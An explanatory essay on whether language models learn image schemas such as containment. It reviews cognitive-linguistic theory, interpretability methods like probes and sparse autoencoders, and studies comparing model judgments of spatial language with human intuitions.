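# Do neural networks learn structure resembling image schemas?

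## Image schemas, and how one would be recognised in a neural network

An image schema is a simple, recurrent pattern, such as containment, support, path or part-whole, that cognitive linguists believe people abstract from bodily experience and reuse in abstract thought. In this view, a child learns the general pattern of one thing inside another from many experiences like dropping blocks into a box or crawling out of a tent. Years later, she uses the same pattern when she says that a friend is in trouble or that the exam is in June. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson introduced the term in two 1987 books, Lakoff's *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* and Johnson's *The Body in the Mind*.

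According to *On defining image schemas* (Mandler and Pagán Cánovas, 2014), Lakoff and Johnson opposed the view that concepts are symbols making up propositions about a reality independent of the mind. They argued that concepts are analog products of sensing and moving, so the concept behind "in" would be more like a moving sketch than a dictionary entry. Johnson's definition, quoted in *Choosing the Right Path* (Hedblom, Kutz and Neuhaus, 2015), begins with "a recurring dynamic pattern", though linguists, including Lakoff, often went on to treat containment as a still picture.

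Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, learn mostly from text and have no experience of putting objects in boxes, yet they handle sentences about boxes well. Either they have learned something like the containment schema, or they rely on something simpler. Finding out which requires a description of the schema precise enough to recognise it by, and a way to examine the network's internal workings.

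### What the schemas consist of

Researchers have not settled on a list of image schemas. Johnson's book gave 27, and Gibbs and Colston (1995), who reviewed the psychological research, reported that linguists had found over two dozen in regular everyday use. The main collection of examples, the Image Schema Catalogue, is labelled rather loosely. De Giorgis and Righetti (2024), in *The time for action has arrived*, point out that it gives each sentence only one schema, so "Sally found an idea in the book" is labelled only OBJECT, even though "in" suggests containment. Six schemas cover 91% of the catalogue's 2,559 entries. The most common are containment and source-path-goal, the pattern of moving from a start along a route to an end.

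Mandler and Pagán Cánovas think part of the confusion comes from using one name for three kinds of structure. Spatial primitives, such as PATH, THING, CONTAINER and CONTACT, are the first building blocks of thought in infancy. Image schemas proper are simple spatial events that the infant builds from these primitives. Schematic integrations come later and add something non-spatial, such as force or emotion. An infant who watches an apple go into a bowl forms the schema THING INTO CONTAINER, and only later understands the event as an apple going into a bowl. When she is old enough to push against a heavy obstacle, she feels the effort (which they call "umph") while she sees the blocked motion. After enough repetitions, the feeling becomes part of the older spatial pattern, and the result is a schematic integration.

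*Towards a Neurosymbolic Reasoning System Grounded in Schematic Representations* (Olivier and Bouraoui, 2025) analyses going in as a combination of three conceptual primitives: object, container and path. When a cat walks into the kitchen from the hall, the cat is the object, the kitchen is the container, and the cat's route is the path. Without a path, the cat would only be in the kitchen, and without a container, it would only be walking. The primitives must also be arranged so that the path starts outside the container and ends inside it. When a cat walks out of the kitchen or past its door, there is also an object, a container and a path, but the cat doesn't go in. A network that registered all three primitives but not their arrangement would therefore not have the schema.

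Theorists disagree about which spatial concepts are primitive. In *Grounding Agent Reasoning in Image Schemas* (2025), Olivier and Bouraoui build support out of contact and up/down. Lakoff and Johnson (1999), in "The Embodied Mind", a chapter of *Philosophy in the Flesh*, instead treat support as elementary and make the central sense of English "on" a composite of above, in contact with, and supported by. They also split "into" into "in" and "to", whereas Mandler and Pagán Cánovas include INTO whole in their list of 19 suggested primitives. Failing to find a separate path component in a network's handling of "into" would therefore count against Lakoff and Johnson's catalogue but not against Mandler and Pagán Cánovas's. Theorists largely agree on the inferences a schema allows, so those are a firmer basis for recognising one than its list of parts.

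### The logic of containment

A container schema has an inside, a boundary and an outside, and Lakoff and Johnson stress that none of the three makes sense without the others. The boundary can stretch, shrink or bend and still enclose a container, and it needn't be physical. To see a butterfly as being in the garden, a person has to mentally mark out a region of air above the flowerbeds and place the butterfly within it.

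From this structure comes a small logic. If A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C: the coin is in the purse, the purse is in the drawer, so the coin is in the drawer. Lakoff and Johnson say that no one needs to perform a deduction here, because a drawing of nested rings makes the conclusion plain. Olivier and Bouraoui's geometry shows why. For them a point *a* is inside a rectangle *b* when

x_b^min < x_a < x_b^max and y_b^min < y_a < y_b^max,

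that is, when *a* falls strictly between the left and right edges of *b* and strictly between its bottom and top edges. Now put *b* within a larger rectangle *c*, so that x_c^min ≤ x_b^min and x_b^max ≤ x_c^max, and the same for y. Chain the inequalities and x_c^min < x_a < x_c^max follows, so *a* is inside *c*. Nobody had to add a rule of transitivity, since the ordering of the numbers already contains it. Olivier and Bouraoui borrow the term "free ride" for an inference of this sort, from Shimojima's work on diagrams. Their own example uses a path: put Alice, Bill and Charles on a line by age, with Alice older than Bill and Charles younger than Bill, and the line also shows that Alice is older than Charles.

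Containment has other consequences. If the coin is in the purse, the purse is not in the coin. If someone carries the purse upstairs, the coin goes upstairs too. If two coins are in the purse, neither is in the other.

Transitivity by itself is a poor fingerprint, because other relations have it. A spoke is part of a wheel, the wheel is part of the car, and the spoke is part of the car. Dogs are mammals, mammals are animals, dogs are animals. English adds to the confusion by using "in" for nearly everything (the engine in the car, the dog in the class of mammals). The three relations come apart on other questions:

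| | Coin in the purse (containment) | Wheel of the car (part-whole) | Dog among mammals (kind) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the smaller item away | The purse is still a whole purse | The car is incomplete | Makes no sense: a dog cannot leave the mammals |
| Move the larger item | The coin moves too | The wheel moves too | A kind has no location to move from |
| Pass on a property of the larger item | The purse is leather, the coin is not | The car seats five, the wheel does not | Mammals have backbones, so dogs do |

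Inferences that combine parthood and containment can also show whether a system distinguishes the two. If a wheel is part of a car and the car is in a garage, the wheel is in the garage. The inference fails when the order is reversed. If a coin is in a purse and the purse is part of a stage costume, the coin is not part of the costume. A system with only a general sense that smaller things belong with bigger things would get one of these wrong.

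Lakoff and Johnson list part-whole as a separate schema, and the table of primitives that Olivier and Bouraoui reproduce has separate entries for CONTAINED and PART_OF. Mandler and Pagán Cánovas have no entry for parts. None of these lists includes the relation of being a kind of something. It gets confused with containment because, according to Lakoff and Johnson, people often picture a category as a container with smaller categories inside it. The nested circles that students draw to check a syllogism come from the same picture, which leaves out typical and untypical members, degrees of membership and fuzzy edges. In a network, a neat nesting of "dog" within "mammal" within "animal" could be good evidence about categories without being evidence about physical containment, such as coins in a purse.

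### The evidence in people, and a dispute about bodies

The best evidence that humans have a containment schema before they have words comes from infants, and Mandler and Pagán Cánovas have collected it by age. At about three months, infants know that a container must have an opening for something to go in, and that the contents move with the container. By four months, they can tell a tight fit from a loose one. By four and a half months, and possibly as early as two, they know that a wide object will not fit into a narrow container. They do not grasp that a tall object will stick out of a short container until seven and a half months, although they understand by four months that height matters when an object goes behind a screen.

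That gap between width and height is hard to reconcile with the view that containment is one abstract idea, a bounded region in space, which the child applies to every case. Mandler and Pagán Cánovas take up the linguist Robert Dewell's suggestion that infants attend to things going in and coming out, and care little about regions and boundaries. They see traces of this in adult metaphor. People readily say that a country is in someone's heart or that the whole world is in his hands, although the contents are too big for the container, but metaphors in which inside and outside can be swapped are much harder to find.

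Infants also carry a pattern over from one action or sense to another. Piaget described how his 11-month-old daughter tried to copy his blinking. She opened and shut one hand, did the same with her mouth, and later hid behind a pillow and took it away again. Infants of 9 to 12 months tend to look at an upward arrow when they hear rising tones.

The evidence for image schemas in adults comes more from language. Korean speakers must mark whether containment is tight or loose and English speakers may leave this out, but both languages express containment. In experiments, adults still seem to notice a mismatch in width more easily than one in height when an object goes into a container, apparently a holdover from infancy. Distance also affects people's judgments of duration more than the reverse. Support from neuroscience was weakest, at least in 1999, when Lakoff and Johnson conceded that they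 had no strong neurophysiological evidence that abstract reasoning uses the mechanisms of perception and movement.

Lakoff and Johnson relied on computational models. Terry Regier had built a neural network that received simple geometric figures on a model retina, each with a correct description, and learned to apply spatial terms to new figures in languages that divide up space quite differently. Srini Narayanan had shown that a model of motor control, combined with a model of metaphor, could draw the right conclusions from economic news such as "France fell into a recession and Germany pulled it out". Lakoff and Johnson call these models existence proofs because they show that one mechanism can do both perceptual and conceptual tasks. They don't prove that people's brains work that way, and they are even weaker evidence about language models that learn from text, because their designers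 built in the bodily structure. Regier's network had maps of the visual field, orientation-sensitive cells and a "filling-in" mechanism modelled on human vision, which it relied on heavily for containment.

The main dispute in the theory is whether bodily origin is part of the definition of an image schema. Lakoff and Johnson hold that it is. They define an embodied concept as a neural structure that is part of the sensorimotor system or makes use of it, and they argue that the body gives the concept its content. This is a stronger claim than that concepts need a brain to run on, which their opponents would accept. They imagine a planet of stationary spheres that perceive equally well in every direction, and conclude that such beings would have no concept of front or back. Evans and Green (2006), in a textbook account of embodiment, summarise the position similarly, as the view that the nature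 of human bodies is directly responsible for the structure of human concepts.

Mandler and Pagán Cánovas would give the body a smaller role in the definition. Infants form the foundations of their concepts in the first six or seven months, when they can't crawl, can lift very little, and mostly watch. Mandler and Pagán Cánovas find no data showing that infants of that age have any concept of force or of other inner feelings. They add that even adults can't picture force. Someone who imagines a car crash sees the car break up, not the force that breaks it. They would therefore keep the term "image schema" for what one can picture and classify felt force under schematic integrations. Part of this argument rests on an absence of data, which makes it less secure. The linguist Leonard Talmy's widely accepted analysis also gives force a basic role, with one party stronger and the other weaker.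 Mandler and Pagán Cánovas answer that his diagrams need arrows to show the force and don't explain how a mind represents "stronger".

The dispute about infants also affects what one can ask about a neural network. If image schemas must by definition originate in the body, a network that learns only from text has none, whatever anyone finds inside it. Settling the question by definition seems a poor approach. Such a network would not automatically qualify under Mandler and Pagán Cánovas's definition either, because they require spatial imagery, which sighted people get from looking and blind people from hearing and gesture. But their work shows that one can describe the pattern (things, boundaries, routes) without mentioning muscles. One can therefore look for the pattern first and study its origin separately, which researchers do by comparing text-only networks with systems that see or act.

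### Looking inside a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each position has a running activation vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A direction is a line in this space along which some concept or relation varies. For example, activations for cheerful sentences might lie towards one end of the line and activations for gloomy sentences towards the other.

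Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier or regression, on many examples to predict a property from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and expresses each activation as a sum of a few of them. A person or another language model then labels each feature after looking at the texts on which it is active. With both methods, researchers only observe the activations. In an intervention, they change the activations during a run, by swapping in activations from another run (patching) or adding a vector (steering), and check whether the output changes as predicted.

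Observing a neuron can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network that Alec Radford and colleagues built in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found that one of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable, so the information was there. They then fixed the neuron's value while the network generated text. The network wrote negative reviews when the value was zero and positive reviews when it was one, which showed that it used the neuron.

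Li and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a definition of a "world model", a term that people in the field had been using in several incompatible ways. Take a short story about a coin, a purse and a drawer. The world W is the scene itself. An observation function α turns it into data X, here the text of the story. The first part of the network, f₁, turns X into activations Z, and the rest, f₂, turns Z into the output Y. Let M be a much simplified picture of the scene, say a list of what is in what. The network contains M as a world model if there are a function φ₁ from the world to M and a function g from the activations to M such that

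φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

Under this definition, the list a person writes after looking at the scene matches the list a probe g reads off the activations after the network has processed the story. Both the person's labelling and the probe have to be simple (linear, for instance, or something a human labeller can do quickly). Otherwise, a complicated enough g could compute the list itself, and any network would count as containing a model of almost anything.

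Further conditions remove the boring cases:

- The model is learned if no equally simple function gets M straight from the input X. Otherwise the structure was lying in the data and f₁ deserves no credit.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function gets M from the output Y. It is no surprise to find sentiment inside a network whose job is to report sentiment.
- It is causal if M predicts some aspect A of the output. Formally h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g, where h picks out that aspect and φ₂ computes it from M, and the equation should go on holding for activations that researchers have altered.
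- It is local if all this holds only for some worlds, such as stories of one type. Li and colleagues suspect that in general-purpose systems no one will find anything better than local models.

They treat the equations as approximate, so a network may have a partial world model and also use rules of thumb. Their example is a network that learned the board game Othello from sequences of moves. Its activations contain a map of the board, but it still relies on brittle rules of thumb for many predictions.

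The definition covers much of what image schemas involve, but it is limited to the state of the world and explicitly excludes the results of actions. It therefore fits being inside something better than going into it, although the developmental evidence suggests that going in comes first in development.

### Five tests

A relation that a probe can find may still fail to be an image schema in several ways. The following tests build on the definition by Li and colleagues and add criteria specific to image schemas.

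1. Decoding. A probe can recover the relation from the activations. The relation has two places, so the probe has to recover which thing is in which, and not only that the sentence has something to do with containers.

2. Generality. The same probe or direction works for unrelated objects. If researchers fit it on coins and purses, it should work on letters and envelopes, on submarines and harbours, and on invented words ("the dax is in the wug"). Mandler and Pagán Cánovas report a human counterpart: infants of three or four months can discriminate above from below, but only between six and seven months do they treat the relation as independent of the objects that stand in it.

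3. Inference. The representation supports the conclusions that containment supports, and not the ones that belong to parthood or kind. After "Mia took the purse to the kitchen", the activations should put the coin in the kitchen, although no sentence mentions the coin again. They should not make the coin a part of the purse.

4. Abstract reuse. The same structure is at work when the matter is not spatial. Olivier and Bouraoui give a range of cases that ought to share one schema: "Bill is in the house", "Berlin is in Germany", "to be in love", and the mathematical statement that 2 is an element of the natural numbers. A network might have one excellent mechanism for boxes and an unrelated one for love, in which case it would have a spatial relation and no image schema. Experiments on conceptual metaphor, the systematic mapping of one domain onto another, bear on this test.

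5. Dependence. The model's output depends on the representation. If an intervention changes "in the purse" to "in the drawer" in the activations, the model's answer to "Where is the coin?" should change to match, and so should its answers about whatever follows from the coin's position.

A network can pass some of these tests and fail others. Li and colleagues give the clearest example of information that can be decoded but isn't used. Suppose a network's activations have two parts, and the first contains a perfect world model, but the rest of the network reads only the second. A probe would find the world model even though the network's behaviour doesn't depend on it. This is plausible because activations can have thousands of dimensions, and some linear function of them will often pick out a simple fact about the world, whether or not anything downstream uses it. Conversely, a model can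 give all the right answers about coins and drawers from memorised patterns. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict every next board in noughts and crosses, and few people would say that the table has a model of the game.

Correct answers from a larger system also don't show what is in the network it uses. Olivier and Bouraoui's program solves 91% of a set of logical deduction puzzles. The language model GPT-4 translates each puzzle into positions along a path, and a separate solver does the reasoning. Olivier and Bouraoui put the schema in the prompt and the solver themselves. The result is a fair demonstration that image schemas are useful and can be written as code.

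Bodily origin is deliberately excluded from the five tests, so a network could pass them all without anyone having to decide whether it is embodied in Lakoff and Johnson's strong sense.

### The rival explanation

A simpler explanation for apparent image schemas is word co-occurrence. "Coin" turns up near "purse", "milk" near "bottle" and "prisoner" near "cell", and a table of such counts contains a surprising amount of information about the world, even without a neural network. Li and colleagues make the point with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs such as word2vec and GloVe assign to words. These became famous because simple arithmetic on them solves analogies: one direction takes a country to its capital, and another tracks gender. This structure was already in the data, since a plain linear compression of the co-occurrence counts, which the GloVe developers ran as a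 baseline, came remarkably close to the full method. Li and colleagues raise the same doubt about a well-known finding that the activations of language models contain linear maps of geography and historical time. They say more work would be necessary to show that the network had learned the maps and had not just carried them over from the data.

When a probe trained to detect containment correctly reports that the coin is in the purse, the network may have represented a relation, or its activations may only reflect that coins and purses go together. In the second case, the probe has learned which nouns usually go inside which, and it should succeed on ordinary sentences but fail on ones that describe unusual arrangements. Experimenters can test this with "the box is in the bag" and "the bag is in the box", which contain the same words but describe opposite arrangements. Because a probe could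 learn that the first noun is always the contents, they also need to include sentences such as "the bag holds the box". Using invented words removes familiar associations altogether. Another check, which Li and colleagues take from earlier work on probing, is to replace the network's first layers with a random function and train the probe again. If the probe does just as well, the network's own processing added nothing that the probe needed.

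Co-occurrence can explain success on some of the five tests more easily than on others. It can easily produce decoding, and some generality, since "envelope" and "purse" appear in similar contexts. It may even account for part of abstract reuse, because people write "in trouble" and "in the house" with the same preposition, and a network could group the two for that reason alone. It is much less likely to produce correct inferences about unusual arrangements in a story that no one has written before. The inference test is therefore the most informative of the five when researchers use odd objects, especially if they combine it with an intervention.

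### A feature for a topic

A feature that represents a topic can easily be mistaken for one that represents a relation. For example, Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features from language models, has an entry for a feature of Gemma-2B, a small, openly available Google model. The feature is one of 16,384 that the researcher Joseph Bloom extracted from the residual stream at layer 6 with a sparse autoencoder. Its label is "specific keywords related to engineering designs or systems that involve containers or containment". Someone searching for a containment schema would stop at this entry, although the label describes a topic rather than the relation of one thing being inside another.

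The language model GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the label, which is a guess at what the feature's active tokens have in common. The entry also lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely as the network's next output, and these suggest a narrower feature tied to the word "container". The top ten are all forms of that word, with differences in capitalisation, number and leading space, and include the fragment "TAINER". None is a related word such as "inside", "lid", "empty" or "holds". Layer 6 comes before much of the network's processing, though, so later layers may do more with the feature than this direct reading shows. The feature is active on about three tokens in a thousand.

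On this evidence, the feature marks the word "container" and its surroundings. Its activation is a single number at each token position, and a number that rises when containers are the subject does not specify what is in what. The feature would probably be active for both "the container is in the crate" and "the crate is in the container", and also for a sentence about the price of container shipping, in which nothing is inside anything. The entry gives no reason to think that it responds to a letter in an envelope, which is where the generality test would start. As for dependence, steering with this feature would most likely make the model write "container" more often, which would be a real effect on the output but unrelated to where the letter is.

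None of this is evidence that Gemma-2B lacks a representation of containment. If it has one, it may well be spread over several features, or it may lie in binding, the network's way of tracking which item goes with which place. Searching feature labels for the word "containment" would miss it in either case.

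## Experiments that compare models' answers with human spatial intuitions

Psychologists who study image schemas in adults mostly ask people questions about words, and researchers can put the same questions to a language model. In *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*, Wicke and Wachowiak (2024) repeated three experiments first run on students at American universities between 1994 and 2001. They describe their study as the first of its kind. Earlier researchers had trained a language model to sort sentences into eight image schemas, with 57% to 80% accuracy depending on the language. That model needed more than a thousand labelled examples, whereas Wicke and Wachowiak questioned existing models without training them further. The models they tested, mainly versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2, date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are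 a historical baseline.

### Standing, being on, and pointing up

In the first experiment, Raymond Gibbs and colleagues gave 27 students 32 phrases containing the verb "stand", such as "the clock stands on the mantle" and "to stand the test of time". The students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly each phrase related to balance, verticality, centre-periphery, resistance and linkage. Gibbs's team also ran a version with synonyms, in which "stand the test of time" became "pass the test of time". In the second experiment, Dinara Beitel and colleagues used the same method with 24 students and the preposition "on", as in "there is a physician on call". These students rated the phrases for support, pressure, constraint, covering and visibility. Neither team included containment or part-whole. Of the ten schemas they tested, support is probably the closest to containment.

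In the third experiment, Daniel Richardson and colleagues asked 173 students to match each of 30 verbs, such as "lifted", "pushed" and "respected", to one of four simple drawings with an arrow pointing up, down, left or right. Wicke and Wachowiak gave text-only models the four options as words and then as typed arrows. They gave models that accept images the original drawings.

They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares how the model and the students rank the items. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the two rating experiments, the table gives the average correlation across schemas. For the verbs, it gives the correlations for horizontal and vertical choices, shown as a range where they differ.

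| Model | "Stand" | Synonyms | "On" | Verbs, options as words | Verbs, options as arrows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.53–0.54 | 0.68–0.79 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3, base | nearly always answered 4 | nearly always answered 4 | no usable average | 0.68 | 0.16–0.17 |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
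| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.82–0.83 |

A correlation of 0.6 is fairly high for a system with no physical experience of standing, but it leaves nearly two thirds of the variation in the students' rankings unexplained. Some of that may be noise, since a second group of 27 students wouldn't give exactly the same ratings. GPT-4 and the tuned GPT-3 did about as well with the synonyms as with the original phrases, so their agreement with the students didn't depend on the word "stand". For support, GPT-4's correlation was 0.62 and the tuned GPT-3's was 0.48, while neither LLaMA model had a statistically significant correlation.

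The models also used the scale differently from people. They tended towards the extremes, and the LLaMA models mostly answered 4 or 7. GPT-4 gave "the barometer stands at 30 inches" a 1 for verticality, while the students averaged 4.71. It also gave the clock on the mantle a 1 for balance, while the students averaged 4.46.

That second error depended on the prompt. The students had seen all the phrases and could compare them, but the models were shown one phrase at a time because they often repeated the same number when given a long list. When Wicke and Wachowiak showed GPT-4 the clock phrase together with "stand in awe", its balance rating for the clock phrase rose from 1 to 4.

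With the verbs, the models tended to pick the first option, so Wicke and Wachowiak tested each one with all 24 orders of the options. They also grouped up with down and left with right, because agreement on the exact direction was weaker. GPT-4's correlation of 0.82 therefore means that it largely agreed with the students about which verbs are horizontal and which are vertical. On the individual arrows, its correlation was highest for up (0.70) and lowest for left (0.18).

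Models given the drawings as images did worse. A version of GPT-4 with vision reached a correlation of about 0.57, and two versions of IDEFICS, an open model, showed none. One of the IDEFICS versions chose the left-pointing drawing every time, whatever the verb. Wicke and Wachowiak attribute the poor results to training on natural images, which does little to prepare a model for reading circles, squares and arrows. This seems plausible. If it is right, the models failed to read the diagrams, and the result has little bearing on whether vision helps a network learn image schemas.

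### Verbs that involve the body

If understanding a metaphor requires bodily experience, language models should have the most trouble with metaphors about bodily actions. Wicke (2023) tested this in *LMs stand their Ground* with 1,438 items from Fig-QA, a collection of metaphors that people wrote for the dataset. Each item has two possible interpretations. Given "She dances like a turtle", the model should assign a higher probability to "she dances poorly" than to "she dances well". In a paired item, "fairy" replaces "turtle" and the other interpretation is correct. Wicke added ratings from an earlier study, in which 67 students rated how much a verb's meaning involves the human body on a scale from 1 to 7. "Dance" scored 6.50 and "fade" scored 2.36.

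The models did slightly better with more bodily verbs. Wicke tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, and their accuracy ranged from 54% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation between how bodily a verb was rated and a correct answer was positive for all eight models and statistically significant for five, including all four larger ones. The effect was tiny even for GPT-NeoX, which had the highest correlation, 0.073. Its chance of a correct answer was about 3.5 percentage points higher for a verb rated one standard deviation more bodily than another.

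Wicke concludes that the effect appears reliably in models with over a billion parameters, but the evidence for a size threshold is thin. The correction for multiple tests that he and Wachowiak used a year later would leave three of the five results significant, and one of those three comes from the small GPT-3.

He attributes the effect to convention, arguing that metaphors based on the body are so common in writing that a model can learn them without a body. He used a verb's frequency and the age at which people learn it to estimate how conventional a metaphor is, but neither predicted the models' success, and neither did word length or concreteness. His explanation may still be right, since a common verb can appear in an unusual metaphor, but his measurements don't establish it.

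### Newer models

Later studies have mostly used different tasks, so their scores can't be cleanly compared over time. Wicke, Hirlimann and Cunha (2024) used the arrows again and found that prompting models with analogies slightly increased their agreement with people. Bueno, Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Spatial Intuitions of Humans and Large Language and Multimodal Models*, asked people and models to produce and interpret analogies for spatial concepts. The models could do both, but they differed significantly from people in how they abstracted the concepts. The size of the difference varied with the model, the prompt and whether the input included images, and analogy prompts didn't consistently reduce it.

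Righetti and De Giorgis (2025) report a more favourable result in *“Let’s collide with the approaching car head-on” Introducing Synthes-IS*. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to turn metaphorical sentences from the Image Schema Catalogue into literal ones with the same schema. For "It's difficult to put my ideas into words", it wrote "It's difficult to put water into a bottle". They rated 741 of these rewrites from 1 to 7 on whether they kept the schema that human annotators had assigned. The average was 5.97 overall, 5.92 for containment and 6.57 for part-whole.

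This comes closer to testing whether a model reuses one pattern across domains than rating a phrase against a definition does. But the evidence is weaker, because the two raters had built the system themselves and each judged different sentences, so no one could check whether they agreed. The catalogue's loose labels are a problem here too. It labels the sentence about putting ideas into words as OBJECT, but Claude's choice, CONTAINMENT, seems better.

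### An apple in a box in a box

Unlike these studies, *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2026) required a model to work out where something is in short artificial stories about objects and boxes. A language model first lists the relations in a story. A program then arranges these relations in a text grid, and the model answers the question from the grid. The grid is either full, with everything in the story, or pruned, which is meant to keep only what the question needs.

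In one story, box two is inside box one without touching its edge. An orange apple is inside box two, touching box two's edge, and there is also a green object in box one. The question is where the apple is relative to box one. The correct answer is NTPP ("non-tangential proper part"), which means inside and not touching the boundary. The apple is in box one by transitivity, and it can't touch box one's edge because box two doesn't.

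Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, extracted all the relations correctly. The program then wrote the grid as a single column, with box one, the green object, box two and the apple on rows one to four. Labels marked box two as in box one and the apple as in box two. The model answered "below" and "right" from the pruned grid, and "below" and "NTPP" from the full grid, which in this case listed the same objects with the same labels. Rajpal and colleagues counted both answers as wrong because they accepted only the exact set of correct relations.

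The answer "below" probably arose because a lower row means a lower position in most of these grids. Here, though, the apple was on the fourth row only because the program had to put it on some row. "Right" is harder to explain, because the grid has only one column. The second answer is more interesting because the model got the containment right and then added a direction that the story doesn't support.

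In a story with three boxes, Qwen3-32B correctly answered NTPP from the pruned grid, but answered only "below" from a full grid with more objects in it. In a simpler story about one block inside another, it answered correctly from both grids. The model can therefore infer containment through two levels, but whether it does so depends partly on the layout and the number of other objects.

The broader results also depend on the format. On questions that ask for every relation between two things, Qwen3-32B scored 49% when it answered from the story and 70% with the pruned grid. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model run with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, fell from 64% to 60%. These scores cover direction and distance as well as containment. When Rajpal and colleagues built the full grids from the correct relations, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 89% of all the questions in this set, including yes-or-no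 questions, which suggests that faulty grids caused many of its errors.

### What answers can show

A model's agreement with people is weak evidence that it has learned an image schema, because people's spatial intuitions also appear in text. English has phrases such as "high hopes" and "feeling down", so a model could learn to match "hoped" with an upward arrow from word patterns alone. *Using AI to replicate human experimental results* (2025), a study of verbs of motion in expressions about time, found that a language model's responses led to nearly the same conclusions as those of human participants. The paper takes this result as evidence of how much information language contains, and points to work by Max Louwerse, who used language-only models to reproduce many experiments that others had cited as evidence for embodiment.

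This also weakens the original experiments as evidence about people. If a system without a body can produce ratings like the students', the students may also have drawn on their knowledge of English, so their ratings can't show that bodily experience produced them.

High overall agreement can also hide failures on the contrasts that matter most. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication studies in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. In *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025), differences found in people's ratings were often smaller or even reversed in a model's ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues,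 2025) tested small changes of wording that greatly changed the meaning, as swapping the nouns in "the box is in the bag" would. The models' answers then diverged notably from people's, even those of Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in psychology experiments.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. The base version of GPT-3 failed completely when Wicke and Wachowiak asked it for ratings, and failed again when the options were typed arrows, mostly choosing the upward one. With the same verbs and the options written as words, it reached 0.68, so its low scores in the other two formats can't show that it lacked the spatial associations.

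Answers are more informative in cases like the apple story, where word associations can't predict the arrangement. Even then, a model could answer correctly by looking up the sentence about the apple and then the sentence about the box, without any general pattern for containment. Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, "below" and "right", are just as ambiguous, because its activations may still have encoded that the apple was in box one.

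## Probes for spatial relations in a language model's activations

Probes can find spatial information in a model's activations even when its answers are wrong. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether a language model places objects in something like a three-dimensional space. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta whose activations are lists of 3,072 numbers. Their basic sentences all have the same form as "The cup is above the table", with objects drawn from a list of 61 household items and six relations: above, below, to the left of, to the right of, in front of and behind.

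The six relations do not include "in". The paper mentions "inside" once, as a relation that should have little to do with "above", but never tests it, even though its objects include mugs, bags, a vase and a wardrobe. The results therefore concern direction, including the up/down primitive that Olivier and Bouraoui use to build support, and containment needs separate treatment.

### Positions as sums of directions

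Tehenan and colleagues define a spatial world model as a set of objects, each with a position in ordinary three-dimensional space. If a language model has one, the vectors for the relations should have two properties. First, opposite relations are opposite vectors, and independent relations are at right angles:

r_right = −r_left, r_below = −r_above, r_left · r_above = 0,

and likewise for front and behind. Second, a combined relation is the sum of its parts:

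r_above-left ≈ r_above + r_left.

With both properties, one can find an object's position by adding the relations that lead to it. For example, say the cup is above the table and the lamp is to the right of the cup. If the table is at (0, 0), "above" is (0, 1) and "right" is (1, 0), then the cup is at (0, 1) and the lamp is at (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1). The lamp is therefore above and to the right of the table, although neither statement relates the lamp to the table. Changing the signs gives the table's position relative to the lamp, below and to the left.

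The scheme is a little more precise than English. For the sentence "a book is to the left of the lamp", the sum puts the book at (0, 1), exactly where the cup is, but the sentence doesn't specify how far left the book is.

### What the probes found

Tehenan and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token before the full stop to identify which of the six relations the sentence stated. They tested it on objects that were not in its training data. The probe's accuracy was 1.00 at layers 8, 16 and 24 (the paper's method section lists layer 12 instead of 16). A non-linear probe did no better.

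A linear probe has one direction for each relation. The table below compares these directions at layer 24. A score of 1 means that two directions are exactly opposite, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The second column gives scores in the full activation space. The third gives scores for the same directions after principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the axes along which a set of vectors varies most, in this case three. The last column is for the steering experiment described later.

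| Pair | Opposition, full space | Opposition, after PCA | Steering success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above / below | 0.45 | 0.98 | 100% / 100% |
| Left / right | 0.96 | 1.00 | 100% / 79% |
| In front / behind | 0.11 | 0.995 | 62% / 5% |

In the full space, only left and right are close to opposite. Above and below are about 117 degrees apart, and front and behind about 96. Even these angles may overstate how opposed the relations are. According to Tehenan and colleagues, a probe direction points roughly from the average of the other relations towards its own relation. Six such directions would be about 102 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of about −0.2) even if none of the relations had an opposite.

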